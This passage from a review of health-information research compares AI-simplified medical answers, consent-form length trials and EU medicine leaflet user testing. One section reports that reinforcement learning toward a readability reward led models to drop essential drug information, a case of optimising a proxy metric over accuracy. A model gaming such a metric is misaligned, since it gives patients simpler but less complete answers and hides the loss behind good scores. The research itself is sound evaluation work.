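
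The answer's Flesch–Kincaid grade is 5.4. Deleting the sentence about ibuprofen and potassium improves the grade to 3.0 but removes two of the answer's six essential points, so someone who chose by grade alone would pick the worse answer.

Deleting that sentence improves the grade so much because it is the longest and has the longest words. The sentences patients most need will often be like this, since drug names are long and have no short synonyms, and a warning with an exception needs an extra clause. A writer who wants a better grade can lengthen the answer by explaining a hard term or shorten it by dropping the term. Dropping it is less work, and the formula doesn't measure whether the information was kept.

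*Evaluation of Prompts to Simplify Cardiovascular Disease Information* (Mishra, Sarraju and colleagues, 2023), an early study of GPT-4, found that this happens in practice. In spring 2023, the researchers asked the model 25 questions about preventing heart disease, using four kinds of prompt and collecting three answers to each. Two cardiologists checked the answers against a list of points to cover. A question counted as fully answered only if all three answers were complete.

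| Prompt | Median Flesch–Kincaid grade | Median SMOG grade | Questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 13.4 | 14.8 | 20 of 25 |
| With a request for plain language | 9.7 | 12.1 | 8 of 25 |
| With a sample of simplified text to imitate | 3.8 | 7.9 | 8 of 25 |
| With a request for plain language and a list of key points | 8.0 | 10.9 | 25 of 25 |

Asking for plain language lowered the reading level by almost four school grades but left most questions without a full answer. Adding a list of key points to the prompt made every answer complete, and the answers were also slightly easier to read than with the plain-language request alone. So simple text doesn't have to leave things out. The perfect score for completeness is less impressive, though, because the prompt listed the important topics a complete answer should include. Patients usually can't write such a list without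 already knowing the answer, but a company or clinic could write one for common questions.

The results also show how much the grade level depends on the formula. The answers modelled on a sample of simple text had a median grade of 3.8 on Flesch–Kincaid, 7.9 on SMOG and 8.8 on FORCAST, a formula developed for the US Army. The median therefore meets an eighth-grade limit on the first two formulas but exceeds it on FORCAST.

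Training a model to produce better grades can cause similar losses. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RepQA*, built a benchmark of 533 common health questions with answers reviewed by experts. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. Their reward was

−(α × |grade − 6| + β × share of medical terms + γ × trivial),

where "trivial" is 1 for an answer with no real content and 0 otherwise, and α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The model earned most by writing at a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 6 with no words from a list of 2,058 medical terms. Apart from the penalty for trivial answers, the reward didn't depend on whether the information was complete or correct.

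The best version of this training cut the reading grade by 41% on average and the share of medical terms by 73%, but it often lowered accuracy. When someone asked about cholesterol drugs, for example, the trained model still named statins but merged several other types, including fibrates and niacin, into one vague sentence. That may be all right for a curious reader, but it is of little use to a patient who can't take statins and wants to know what else to ask about.

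The reading grade could not have shown the loss of accuracy. On questions that asked for advice, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged grade 5.2 with 73% accuracy when the prompt asked for simple text, and grade 5.4 with 65% accuracy after the training. Training worked better than prompting for Alibaba's similarly small Qwen2.5 7B, which scored about 86% on the same questions without being asked to simplify. When asked for sixth-grade text, it wrote at grade 3.6 and its accuracy fell to 70%. After training, it wrote at grade 5.3 with 75% accuracy. Part of the loss apparently comes from simplifying more than requested.

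Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy by having another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, answer multiple-choice questions using the chatbot's answer as its source. This method detects missing facts well, but GPT-4o-mini can process words like "fibrates" that a patient may not know. The test is therefore little evidence of how much of an answer a patient would understand. A patient might learn more from the simpler answer despite its gaps, but only comprehension tests of AI-simplified text can settle this.

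More careful training may avoid much of the loss. In *MedReadCtrl*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite medical text at whatever grade level the user requested. Experts preferred its versions to GPT-4's by 72% to 23% and rated them more accurate on average. This task was easier than answering a question from scratch, because the model had a source text to follow. Even so, its ratings were lowest for text at the second-grade level.

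GPT-4's ratings fell further, for clarity as well as accuracy. Experts gave it an average of 4.3 points for clarity when it wrote for the eleventh grade but only 2.9 when it wrote for the second. The experts weren't patients and may have disliked childish prose that a weak reader would welcome. But if the simplest versions left out the words that connect one fact to the next, patients could find them harder to follow too.

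## Trials of short and long consent forms

Trials of consent forms directly measure what readers understand, which readability formulas can only estimate. A consent form explains a medical study to people who are deciding whether to join it. Since the 1960s, researchers have randomly assigned people to read longer or shorter forms and then tested their understanding. The forms are much longer than a chatbot's answer. Those for the main COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged over 8,000 words, according to *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026). An average adult would need more than half an hour to read one.

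In most of these trials, people understood about as much from the short form as from the long one. The clearest gains came when researchers also reworded or redesigned the form. When Emanuel and colleagues compared three lengths, the middle one did best.

### The aspirin experiment

Epstein and Lasagna (1969) asked 66 people, nearly all women who worked at a hospital or medical school, whether they would volunteer to take two tablets of either a drug called "acetylhydroxybenzoate" or a placebo the next time they had a headache. Different groups read more or less detailed descriptions of the drug's actions and hazards. The longer the description, the less people understood and the less willing they were to volunteer. A later review, *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013), gives average understanding scores of 67% for a shorter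 form and 45% for the standard one.

Among those who read the longer descriptions, five people missed that the drug could cause fatal reactions, and two others volunteered even though they had a contraindication (a reason not to take the drug). The longer text had given these readers more information about the danger, but they either didn't take it in or didn't act on it.

The drug was aspirin. Once they knew this, 20 of the 21 people who had refused it said they would go on taking aspirin. A full list of hazards had put them off a drug they were happy to use under its usual name. Still, it is reasonable to refuse an unfamiliar headache pill that can occasionally kill, and they changed their minds because they knew from experience how small the danger was.

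### Shorter forms in later trials

Later researchers rarely found such a large effect. Davis and colleagues (1998) shortened a form with help from patients, lowered its reading level from college to seventh grade and added graphics. Nishimura and colleagues report that the study's 183 readers averaged 58% on the new form and 56% on the old one. Stunkel, Benson and colleagues (2010), in *Comprehension and Informed Consent*, gave 138 research volunteers either a standard or a concise form and found that comprehension was about the same with both.

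Dresden and Levitt (2001) did find a large gain with a shorter, revised form. The 100 emergency-room patients they tested scored 88% on the revised form and 72% on the standard one. But as *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* points out, the revised form was also easier to read, with a reading grade of 8.7 instead of 12.0.

Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 22 tests of improved forms, from trials up to September 2010. Some of these forms were shorter, while others had only simpler words or larger type. Nine of the 22 significantly improved comprehension, but the details make that less impressive:

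- Three of the nine came from a single 2007 study of healthy volunteers. When the same lead researcher tested similar revisions on patients in 2010, scores rose by only 2 percentage points, which was not significant.
- Eight of the nine were simulations, in which people only imagined joining a study.
- Seven of the 22 tests involved people deciding about a real study, and only one of these found a gain. In that one, the form asked new mothers to opt out of the study instead of opting in.

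The review's pooled result is hard to believe. Across 11 of the trials, improved forms raised comprehension by 1.73 standard deviations. If that were right, the average reader of an improved form would have outscored about 96% of those who read the original. Yet among the 21 tests for which the review lists scores, the median gain was only 3 percentage points. The trials' results also varied so much that their average means little. Nishimura and colleagues considered it an open question whether shorter forms are better than longer ones.

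The largest test since then took place inside START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) report it in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*. They describe the results of six earlier experiments as mixed. Those six include the one by Stunkel and colleagues and a 2012 trial by Enama and colleagues, and most were small simulations with healthy volunteers. Grady and colleagues studied 4,229 people with HIV who had just agreed to join START. They randomly assigned 154 clinics in 21 countries to use either a standard consent form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821.

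The main question was whether people understood that chance, not a doctor's judgment, would determine when their treatment started. Among people given the standard form, 82.0% answered correctly, compared with 80.2% of those given the concise form. After adjusting for differences between clinics, Grady and colleagues could rule out that the concise form lowered the share of correct answers by more than about 4 percentage points or raised it by more than about 5. The median score on all 16 comprehension questions was 13 in both groups.

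So cutting more than two-thirds of the words made no detectable difference to understanding. One reason may be that the concise form was only about one grade easier to read (9.2 against 10.3), because sponsors and ethics committees resisted bigger changes. Another is that staff explained the study in person, which could have made up for a bad form. At nearly half of the clinics, this usually took an hour or more. Education mattered much more than the form did: 73% of people who had not finished high school answered the main question correctly, compared with 93% of those with postgraduate education.

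### Separating length from wording

START and most of the earlier trials changed length and wording together. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* (Matsui, Lie and colleagues, 2012) came closer to changing length alone. The researchers cut a Japanese form from 10,459 characters to 3,602 and kept the same typeface, number of illustrations and vocabulary level, though they made some expressions plainer. The readers, who averaged about 64 years old, were deciding whether to join a real study of genes and health.

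The researchers then tested readers of both forms on 12 true-or-false statements about privacy, benefits and risks, which both forms covered. Readers of the short form did significantly better on one statement, significantly worse on another and about the same on the other ten. If length alone lowers the share of a text that people take in, readers of the long form, which was three times as long, should have scored clearly worse.

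However, this trial could easily have missed a modest effect. About a third of those who joined the study hadn't read any of the form, and the main comparison included only the 168 people who said they had read at least half. Everyone had also just heard a researcher explain the study.

Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011), in *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet*, changed the wording and layout of a 3,200-word information sheet for a leukaemia trial but removed only repetition. For example, "disease going into complete remission" became "getting rid of the leukemia". They also added a contents list, clearer headings and a short section of key points at the front. They then asked adults aged 55 and over to find and explain 21 facts with the sheet in front of them. Of those with the original sheet, 15% got all 21 right, compared with 66% of those with the new one.

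Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because a reader who missed just one fact in 21 counted as a failure. Readers found and understood 88% of the facts with the original sheet and 97% with the revision. But for one of the most basic facts, what the trial was trying to find out, the figures were 33% and 80%. Most failures with the original sheet happened because readers didn't find the fact, not because they misunderstood it. So better wording and organisation can help readers a great deal in an open-book test, even if the text is not much shorter.

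*A Booklet on Participants' Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research* (Benatar, Mortimer and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial that randomly assigned 282 hospital inpatients in New Zealand to one of three versions of a consent document. The first was a standard form. The second replaced the form's legalistic section on participants' rights with a plain booklet of 1,423 words, less than half as long. The third used the same booklet and also cut and simplified the description of the study. Staff took the documents away and quizzed patients 3 to 24 hours after handing them out.

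| Version | Total words | Questions on rights | Questions on the study | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | 8,124 | 49% | 55% | 52% |
| Booklet, original study description | 6,097 | 64% | 60% | 62% |
| Booklet, shorter study description | 3,074 | 61% | 64% | 62% |

The booklet improved comprehension. Cutting the total length by another half, from 6,097 words to 3,074, did not improve the overall score, even though the shorter study description was also easier to read. The result may understate the benefit of the shortest version, because a third of the patients never completed the quiz, and more patients completed it in the group given that version. If patients who struggled with the other two versions dropped out, the average scores for those versions are too high.

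Patients with the standard form said they spent 22 minutes reading it. Reading all 8,124 words in that time would require a speed of about 370 words a minute, well above the normal range for adults, so many of them must have skimmed or skipped parts.

The best evidence that length itself reduces understanding comes from Alan Tait and colleagues, who tested 640 parents of children awaiting surgery. The parents read about a trial of an invented painkiller in forms that varied in length, reading level, type size and use of graphics. According to *Research uncovers formula for enhancing informed consent* (2013), a news report on the study, writing at a twelfth-grade rather than an eighth-grade level cut the odds of understanding by 75%. Making the form a few pages longer cut them by 71%. If 70% of parents would understand the shorter form, a 71% drop in the odds means that about 40% would understand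 the longer one.

That is a far larger effect than Matsui, Benatar or Grady and their colleagues found. The simulated setting may explain part of the difference, since gains in the Nishimura review were about four times as large in simulations as in real studies. Patients deciding about a real study can ask questions and have a reason to keep reading. Overall, the evidence for clearer writing and layout is more consistent than the evidence for cutting words.

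### The 2026 trial of three lengths

Emanuel and colleagues recruited members of the public instead of patients so they could leave out the standard legal passages that ethics committees often insist on. The 334 participants came from a survey panel that represents US adults, with extra people from minority groups and extra people who hadn't finished high school. The researchers asked them to imagine being patients considering a trial of a drug to prevent strokes.

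The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used the long form in a real trial. For the medium form, the researchers removed repetition, simplified the language, and added tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits. A health literacy firm then edited it. The researchers based the short form on a two-page summary proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Participants read one form online, with a timer on each page to discourage skipping. They then answered 14 questions without being able to look back.

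| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Called the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

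Readers of the medium form scored significantly higher than readers of the other two, by almost two questions out of 14 over the long form and about one and a half over the short form. Average scores for the short and long forms didn't differ significantly, even though the short form had less than a fifth as many words. Neither the long form's readers nor the short form's did significantly better than the medium form's on any question.

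The trial never varied length alone, so it does not prove that a moderate length is best. The medium form had 44% fewer words than the long form, a reading grade almost five years lower, and new tables and timelines. Any of these could explain its higher scores. The layout probably contributed, because the researchers had moved the risks into tables, and scores on the question about the most common risk rose from 31% to 68%, one of the largest gains. In the earlier comparison of tables and prose, readers also understood the same medical facts better from a table.

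The medium and short forms are a better comparison for length because their reading grades were close and both used tables. But they differed in content, so the short form may have done worse because it left out some of the answers.

Short-form readers did significantly worse than medium-form readers on three questions, but Emanuel and colleagues don't report whether the short form contained the answers. The other results suggest that omissions contributed to the lower scores. Short-form readers did nearly as well as medium-form readers on the most common risk and on randomization, and the other 12 questions account for about nine-tenths of the overall gap between the two groups. Short-form readers were also the most likely to want more information about the study's procedures (14.5%, compared with 9.3% for the medium form and 2.9% for the long one).

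The short form's score of 69% could be explained if it lacked the answers to roughly two of the 14 questions, or two or three if readers could guess a missing answer one time in four. This assumes that the medium form contained all 14 answers and that readers of both forms took in the same share of what they read. If the short form did lack those answers, adding a few sentences might have raised its score to the medium form's, at around 1,500 words instead of 3,941.

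The other possibility is that the short form contained every answer but did too little to help readers remember them. At a normal pace, people would spend about 17 minutes on the medium form and 6 on the short one, so readers of the medium form had more time to absorb each point and probably met the main ones more than once. If so, adding a few sentences to the short form wouldn't be enough. The medium form had also been professionally edited, while the FDA had designed its template as a summary to attach to a full form, not to replace one.

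Asking patients what to keep in a shorter form might reduce the risk of omissions. In a study described by Carnegie Mellon University, Krishnamurti and Argo had 118 people with severe asthma read sections of a 17-page form and rank the information they considered critical to their decision. The researchers used these rankings to write a shorter form. In a second group of 83 patients, those who read the shorter form reported absorbing as much as those who read the original. This approach keeps what patients want to know, but they may give a low rank to a warning whose importance they don't yet understand.

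Participants in the 2026 trial also weren't facing a real decision, and they knew the researchers would test them, so they may have read more carefully than patients would. The trial tested forms for only one hypothetical study, and forms for complex cancer trials may be harder to shorten. Emanuel and colleagues had predicted that the medium form would do best, but they did not preregister the trial, so there is no public record of their prediction or planned analysis from before they saw the results. They also didn't correct the question-by-question results for multiple comparisons, so those results are less reliable than the overall scores.

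Emanuel and colleagues report that the medium form neither improved nor reduced comprehension among less educated or minority participants. The average gain may therefore not apply to people with limited health literacy.

### Feeling informed and being informed

About 95% of the participants in the 2026 trial felt well or very well informed, whichever form they had read. In the long-form group, 93% felt this way but only 31% could name the drug's most common risk, so at least 62% felt well informed but could not name that risk. A company that asked only how informed people felt would have concluded that all three forms worked equally well.

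Complaints about length were more informative, but only about the longest form. Many more people called that 7,080-word form too long than said so of the other two. The share who complained was 16% for the three-page form (1,376 words) and 12% for the 14-page form (3,941 words), a difference small enough to be due to chance, even though the 14-page form was almost three times as long. The complaints gave no sign that people understood less from the three-page form than from the 14-page one.

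People deciding about real studies also misjudge their understanding. Matsui and colleagues found no correlation between how well people thought they understood an issue and whether they remembered it correctly. In START, 99% of participants were satisfied with how they had learned about the study, but about one in five didn't know that chance would decide their treatment. Self-ratings sometimes reflect real differences. The New Zealand patients who received the booklet scored higher and rated their understanding slightly higher. But self-ratings didn't reflect the difference of 14 percentage points between the long and medium forms.

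### From thousands of words to a few hundred

These results don't directly identify the best length for a chatbot's answer. Even the short form in the 2026 trial was about one and a half times as long as the 900-word answer about lisinopril, and about three and a half times as long as GPT-5's average reply in the ThReadMed-QA benchmark. So the medium form's success doesn't mean that a chatbot should write 4,000 words, or that 300 words is too few.

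Consent forms also have much more to cut than short health answers do. The medium form had one tested fact for about every 280 words, and the short form had one for every 100. The 48-word answer about lisinopril in the previous section had an essential point for every eight words. The forms surely contained important facts that the 14 questions didn't cover, but the difference is still large. Researchers can halve a consent form mostly by removing repetition and legal language, but halving the lisinopril answer would remove some of its warnings. A 900-word answer with the same six points would have one for every 150 words, which is closer to the consent forms, so it probably has plenty to cut.

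A patient who asks a chatbot about her own medicine also wants the answer, so she may read more of it than people read of a consent form they are handed. But she may have no one to explain what she misses. The START participants could talk to clinic staff, which may have hidden differences in how well they understood the forms. Someone who relies entirely on a chatbot's answer could be more affected by its wording and omissions.

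Very short forms can fail too. In an interview, *Is 'Informed Consent' an Oxymoron?*, the researcher Perrault describes giving participants in an online study a 71-word consent form and the chance to learn more, which none of them took. The title of a 2019 paper by Perrault and McCullock describes concise forms as "appreciated — still not comprehended". People joining a low-risk online study have little reason to care about the details, so patients may behave differently. But a chatbot can't count on patients to ask for what a short answer leaves out.

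A health explanation about as long as a chatbot's answer can leave out an instruction, as happened in the START consent forms. The standard form's section on risks, at 616 words, included an instruction that participants must tell their doctor or nurse about every medicine they take, including herbal ones. The concise form's section, at 211 words, mentioned that HIV medicines can interact with other medicines and cause side effects, but left out the instruction. The concise form may have included it elsewhere, and Grady and colleagues tested understanding of the whole form, not of this section. If those 211 words were a complete answer, the reader would learn about the interactions and side effects but not about the need to tell a doctor or nurse which medicines they take.

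## Medicine leaflets: word counts, user tests and patient behaviour

Medicine leaflets are a closer match for AI health answers than consent forms are, because the leaflet in a box of lisinopril answers much the same question that the woman asked the chatbot. European companies must test their leaflets on members of the public, which few other writers of health information have to do. These tests suggest that people understand most of what they find in a leaflet but often fail to find what they need. Shorter leaflets are easier to search and seem less frightening, but researchers have hardly studied whether they lead people to use medicines more safely.

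### How leaflets became long

In the European Union, the law largely determines what a leaflet contains. Every pack must include a printed leaflet in all official languages of the country where the company sells the medicine, according to *Could paper package leaflet be left out from hospital products*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes a template with six sections: what the medicine is for, what to know before taking it, how to take it, possible side effects, storage, and the contents of the pack. The template dates from 1996, and the leaflet's structure has not changed since 1998, according to *QRD template revision*, a presentation for the agency (Buch, 2023).

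Companies also have a reason to add more than patients need. Presson, an industry analyst, writes that they have been keen to include all relevant information to reduce their risk of liability. A patient can more easily sue over an omitted warning than over one she missed among dozens.

Leaflets also get longer after a medicine goes on sale. Piñero-López, Modamio and colleagues (2016), in *Readability Analysis of the Package Leaflets for Biological Medicines*, counted the words in the Spanish leaflets of 36 medicines in 2007, 2010 and 2013. The average rose from 1,939 words to 2,091 and then 2,238, an increase of 15% in six years. In 2013 the leaflets ranged from 534 to 5,752 words.

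| Section | Average words, 2007 | Average words, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| What the medicine is for | 166 | 168 |
| What to know before taking it | 518 | 618 |
| How to take it | 498 | 471 |
| Possible side effects | 399 | 532 |
| Storage | 102 | 132 |
| Whole leaflet, including any instructions at the end | 1,939 | 2,238 |

Warnings and side effects account for more than three-quarters of the growth, while the section on how to take the medicine became slightly shorter. Piñero-López and colleagues suggest that the extra text may come from safety monitoring, which detects new side effects as more people use a medicine. Each addition may be reasonable, but together they give the patient more to search through.

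The leaflets did not become easier to read, even though the European Commission had recommended short words and sentences in 2009. Their average Flesch–Kincaid grade stayed at about 16.6. That figure is probably too high, because the formula was designed for English, whose words tend to have fewer syllables than Spanish words. A formula made for Spanish rated the average leaflet "standard". A leaflet's length was almost unrelated to its reading grade, as expected.

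Newer counts are scarce. Pires, Rosa and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a new tool for evaluating subjects’ satisfaction*, used 12 Portuguese leaflets of 924 to 3,487 words in 2014, but they had deliberately picked six long ones and six short ones. US pharmacists hand out Medication Guides with some prescription drugs. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies, reports that an audit of 185 of these guides found an average of 1,923 words, about five times the length of GPT-5's average reply in the ThReadMed-QA benchmark.

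### How the European user test works

User tests became compulsory for new medicines in the EU in November 2005. A typical test has five steps:

1. The company writes 12 to 15 questions about the facts that matter most for safe use, such as the dose and who must not take the medicine.
2. It recruits 20 people who might plausibly use the medicine, including some who rarely read documents at work. A few others try out the questions first.
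3. An interviewer gives each person the leaflet and asks the questions in a different order from the text.
4. For each question, the person finds the relevant passage and then explains it in their own words.
5. If several people have trouble with the same question, the company revises the leaflet and tests it again.

Under the European Commission's guideline, 90% of participants should be able to find the information for each question, and 90% of those who find it should be able to show that they understand it. This means 81% of all participants should succeed on each question, which in practice is 16 out of 20.

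With so few people, luck strongly affects the result. If 30% of all patients would fail a question, a group of 20 still has a 24% chance of passing it. A good leaflet can also fail by chance. If 90% of patients would succeed on each question, and results are independent between questions, the leaflet has only about a 52% chance of passing all 15 at the first attempt. The test is therefore better for finding faults than for certifying that a leaflet works.

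### What a pass leaves open

A leaflet can pass the user test at almost any length, because the test is open-book and doesn't compare the leaflet with a shorter version. Fifteen questions on a 2,238-word leaflet is about one per 150 words, so a company could add several paragraphs that none of the questions cover.

Participants also read the leaflet because an interviewer asks them to, but many people don't read leaflets at home. In a German trial of ibuprofen leaflets, researchers asked all 69 patients who received a leaflet to read it carefully, but only 52 were known to have read it.

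Even so, the method has exposed serious problems. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison between a leaflet that followed the European Commission's model and one that followed principles of information design. Each leaflet was tested with 20 readers and 15 questions. The Commission-style leaflet reached the pass mark on three questions, and the alternative reached it on eight.

In a larger study of three leaflets that complied with EU rules, readers found only 75% of the topics they looked for but understood about 90% of what they found. The overall success rate was therefore about 68%, well below the guideline's 81% target. Most failures occurred because readers couldn't find the topic, as with the leukaemia information sheet that Knapp and colleagues tested. Redesigning the leaflets helped people find more topics, find them faster and understand them better.

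The official template went untested for years. In *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) compared it with an alternative that grouped, ordered and worded the headings differently. According to Yang and colleagues, the 128 participants found information more successfully with the alternative, and 68% of those with a preference chose it.

Readers can also do well on each question but poorly overall. In a US test of a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, 710 people read the instructions. At least 90% got each main step right, but only 81% got the full sequence right: checking for an overdose, giving the drug and calling for help. Likewise, if 90% of readers knew each of the six essential points about lisinopril, only about half might know all six.

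### Tests of shorter leaflets

In the PAINT survey by the German researcher Jörg Fuchs and colleagues, patients needed significantly more time to find information in original package inserts than in shortened versions, according to an article in Hospital Pharmacy Europe. This is useful but unsurprising, since the shorter inserts had less text to search, and it doesn't show that patients understood more or used the medicine better. The same article mentions cutting the manufacturers' addresses for each EU country, which can take up a quarter of the space and which patients would hardly miss.

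Some researchers treat 1,500 words as the upper limit for a readable leaflet. Pires and colleagues used it to separate long leaflets from short ones because unnamed "previous studies" had found that leaflets below it tended to be easy to read and understand. They couldn't confirm the limit themselves, because they measured satisfaction rather than comprehension. Participants rated 14 features, including font size and sentence length, but not the leaflet's total length.

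There is little reason to expect understanding to drop suddenly at 1,500 words. In the memory experiments by McDonald and colleagues, people recalled a steadily smaller share of the items as lists grew. The 1,500-word threshold may be a reasonable target for someone cutting a 2,200-word leaflet, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a 300-word and a 900-word chatbot answer, since both are far below it.

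Experiments with one-page leaflets are stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues describe a US trial that randomly assigned 1,397 adults to a four-page Medication Guide or one of two one-page prototypes. People who read either prototype scored higher on comprehension than those who read the Medication Guide, but they did no better when asked to apply the information to a decision. In another experiment, with 1,119 adults, adding background text about a drug's side effects reduced understanding of them.

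In *Role of Information Anxiety and Information Load*, Bapat, Patel and Sansgiry (2017) studied how leaflets make people feel. They showed 360 university students in Houston three kinds of leaflet: the leaflets pharmacies were handing out, an existing one-page, text-only version, and a new one-page version with headings, symbols and a coloured box for the most important facts. The students rated each on scales from 1 to 7.

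| | Pharmacy leaflet | One page, text only | One page, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information overload | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Anxiety | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Intention to read | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

On all three measures, the plain one-page version accounted for almost three-quarters of the improvement, and the new design added the rest. This suggests that brevity mattered more than design, although the versions also differed in wording. The long leaflets caused the most anxiety when students imagined having a life-threatening disease. With the new design, students were less anxious when they imagined having the disease than when they imagined picking up a routine refill.

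Bapat and colleagues didn't test comprehension, and healthy students with an average age of 24 are a poor substitute for patients. But they cite an earlier study in which people were more likely to feel confused and overwhelmed if a leaflet went into too much depth or covered too few topics. For the woman taking lisinopril, that would favour a sentence on each essential point over three paragraphs on one of them.

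The biggest gap in this research is what happens after people read the leaflet. Yang and colleagues found no study directly showing that changing a leaflet or label reduced medication errors, side effects or hospital admissions.

### When side effects frighten patients

A long list of side effects can put people off a medicine they need. In *Patient information leaflets*, Herber, Gies and colleagues (2014) held six focus groups with 35 German patients taking tablets for diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. Almost all of them found their leaflets frightening. In five of the six groups, people said they had stopped taking a medicine after reading the leaflet. One man's wife became too anxious to take her tablets, so he told her to throw the leaflet away and take them.

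Focus groups can show that this happens but not how often. Herber and colleagues also cite a German survey in which a quarter of participants said they had stopped taking their medicine after reading about side effects. But Bapat and colleagues report that when US researchers first tried out leaflets for three types of drug, patients did not return more prescriptions or report more side effects. *Factors that Facilitate and Hinder the Comprehension of Patient Information Leaflets (PILs)* (Medina-Córdoba, Cadavid and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 51 studies and found that patients describe fear and anxiety, but studies measuring these feelings had not found a significant change.

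Part of the fear comes from wording. EU leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects 1 to 10 people in 100. When researchers asked 120 patients taking statins what the word meant, the average guess was 34%. Patients who saw the equivalent numbers guessed 8%. For "rare", which means fewer than 1 in 1,000, the guesses were 18% and 2%. Using a number instead of the word makes the side effect less frightening without removing it from the leaflet.

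Expecting harm can also cause symptoms, which doctors call the *nocebo effect*. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which everyone took a placebo. Of those who read the standard description of side effects, 55% blamed the tablet for symptoms they noticed, compared with 39% of those who read a more positive description.

Most of the German patients still wanted leaflets to list side effects, but only the common ones. Leaving out the rare ones would be dangerous for lisinopril, which can cause swelling of the face, lips or tongue. This affects well under one patient in 100, but it can block the airway. Writers who shorten a list of side effects need to consider how serious each one is and whether the patient can do anything about it, as well as how often it occurs.

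### The ibuprofen trial

In *Nocebo effects of a simplified package leaflet compared to unstandardised oral information*, Prediger, Meyer and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 102 people having orthopaedic surgery in Cologne to one of three groups. The first received a simplified leaflet about ibuprofen, the second a standard EU leaflet, and the third only the usual spoken advice, which included little or nothing about side effects. The researchers interviewed the patients two or three days after they left hospital.

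The simplified leaflet used plain language, left out repetition and gave different numbers. The standard leaflet listed stomach and bowel problems as affecting more than one person in ten, a figure that includes people who would have had them without ibuprofen. The simplified leaflet listed only the extra cases that ibuprofen caused, about one person in 100, and added that 99 in 100 had no such problem.

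| | Simplified leaflet | Standard leaflet | Spoken advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a side effect | 6 of 35 | 8 of 34 | 4 of 33 |
| Took ibuprofen as instructed | 9 of 12 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 9 |
| Felt they had learned about its effectiveness | 16 of 23 | 16 of 28 | – |
| Felt they had learned about its side effects | 17 of 23 | 21 of 28 | – |
| Anxiety about side effects, out of 10 | 0.9 | 2.8 | – |

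The trial was a pilot, and most of these differences could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 600 patients in each group to detect a difference as small as the one in side effects between the two leaflets. The adherence results cover only 28 people, because most patients took ibuprofen only when they felt they needed it. The knowledge results are patients' own opinions, not test scores.

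Lower anxiety is the most convincing result. The difference is large for such a small trial, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. But only patients who had read their leaflet answered the question about anxiety, and the leaflets differed in wording, numbers and layout as well as length. Some patients also noticed that the simplified leaflet had no advice for particular groups, such as pregnant women. For a larger trial, Prediger and colleagues planned to put that information on a website linked from the leaflet.

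### Why some patients need the full leaflet

Patients who received no leaflet reported the fewest side effects. Prediger and colleagues still oppose withholding leaflets, because patients have a right to information about their treatment and need it to share in decisions. A woman who would refuse a drug because of a rare but serious risk can't make that choice if someone else decides not to mention the risk.

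People can also use a leaflet as a reference, without reading it from start to finish. The German patients wanted drug interactions in the leaflet so they could look them up, because their doctors sometimes forgot to discuss them or lacked the time. When people use a leaflet this way, an extra paragraph about breastfeeding adds little work for those who don't need it, as long as its heading lets them skip it. But this justifies a longer leaflet only if people can find what they look for, and readers of the three EU leaflets missed a quarter of the topics.

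A chatbot's answer can be less complete if the patient already has a good leaflet, but she may not have one. Yang and colleagues describe a US study in which trained shoppers collected prescriptions for lisinopril and metformin, a diabetes drug, from 365 pharmacies. Six per cent received no written information. Of the leaflets for lisinopril, only 3% met at least 80% of the criteria for useful information. A chatbot that leaves out the warning about potassium on the assumption that the leaflet includes it could therefore be wrong.

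### Plans for shorter leaflets

The FDA wants to replace Medication Guides and similar leaflets with a single page in a standard format. According to the FDA's *Patient Medication Information (PMI)*, the page would give the essential facts about a prescription drug and basic directions for using it. Pharmacies would provide it on paper unless the patient asked for an electronic copy. It would not replace detailed instructions for use or a conversation with the pharmacist.

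Public comments on the proposal closed in November 2023. In September 2025, the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda* (2025) still listed it among the FDA's long-term actions. A bill in the US House of Representatives (2025) would have required a one-page paper leaflet. RAPS (2026), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the government moved the proposal to the final rule stage in August 2026. The FDA has not yet issued the final rule, and the proposal allows five years to phase it in.

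The EU is making smaller changes. In July 2024, an EMA working group decided to develop a "key information section" for leaflets, although it shared many of the concerns raised about the idea (Buch (2024), in *Update of the QRD template*). The agency then proposed a revised template. IATF (2025), a task force of pharmaceutical industry associations, welcomed many of the draft's changes but called them an interim update and asked for a fuller revision to shorten leaflets.

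The evidence for a key information section is mixed. Yang and colleagues describe an 80-person comparison in which people liked a section of headlines, but it didn't help them find or understand information. In a later test with 20 people, 90% turned to the headlines at the start, but they used them in only 39% of the searches where the headlines could have helped. The new section will make leaflets longer unless regulators cut something else.

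## What people understand after reading or using AI health answers

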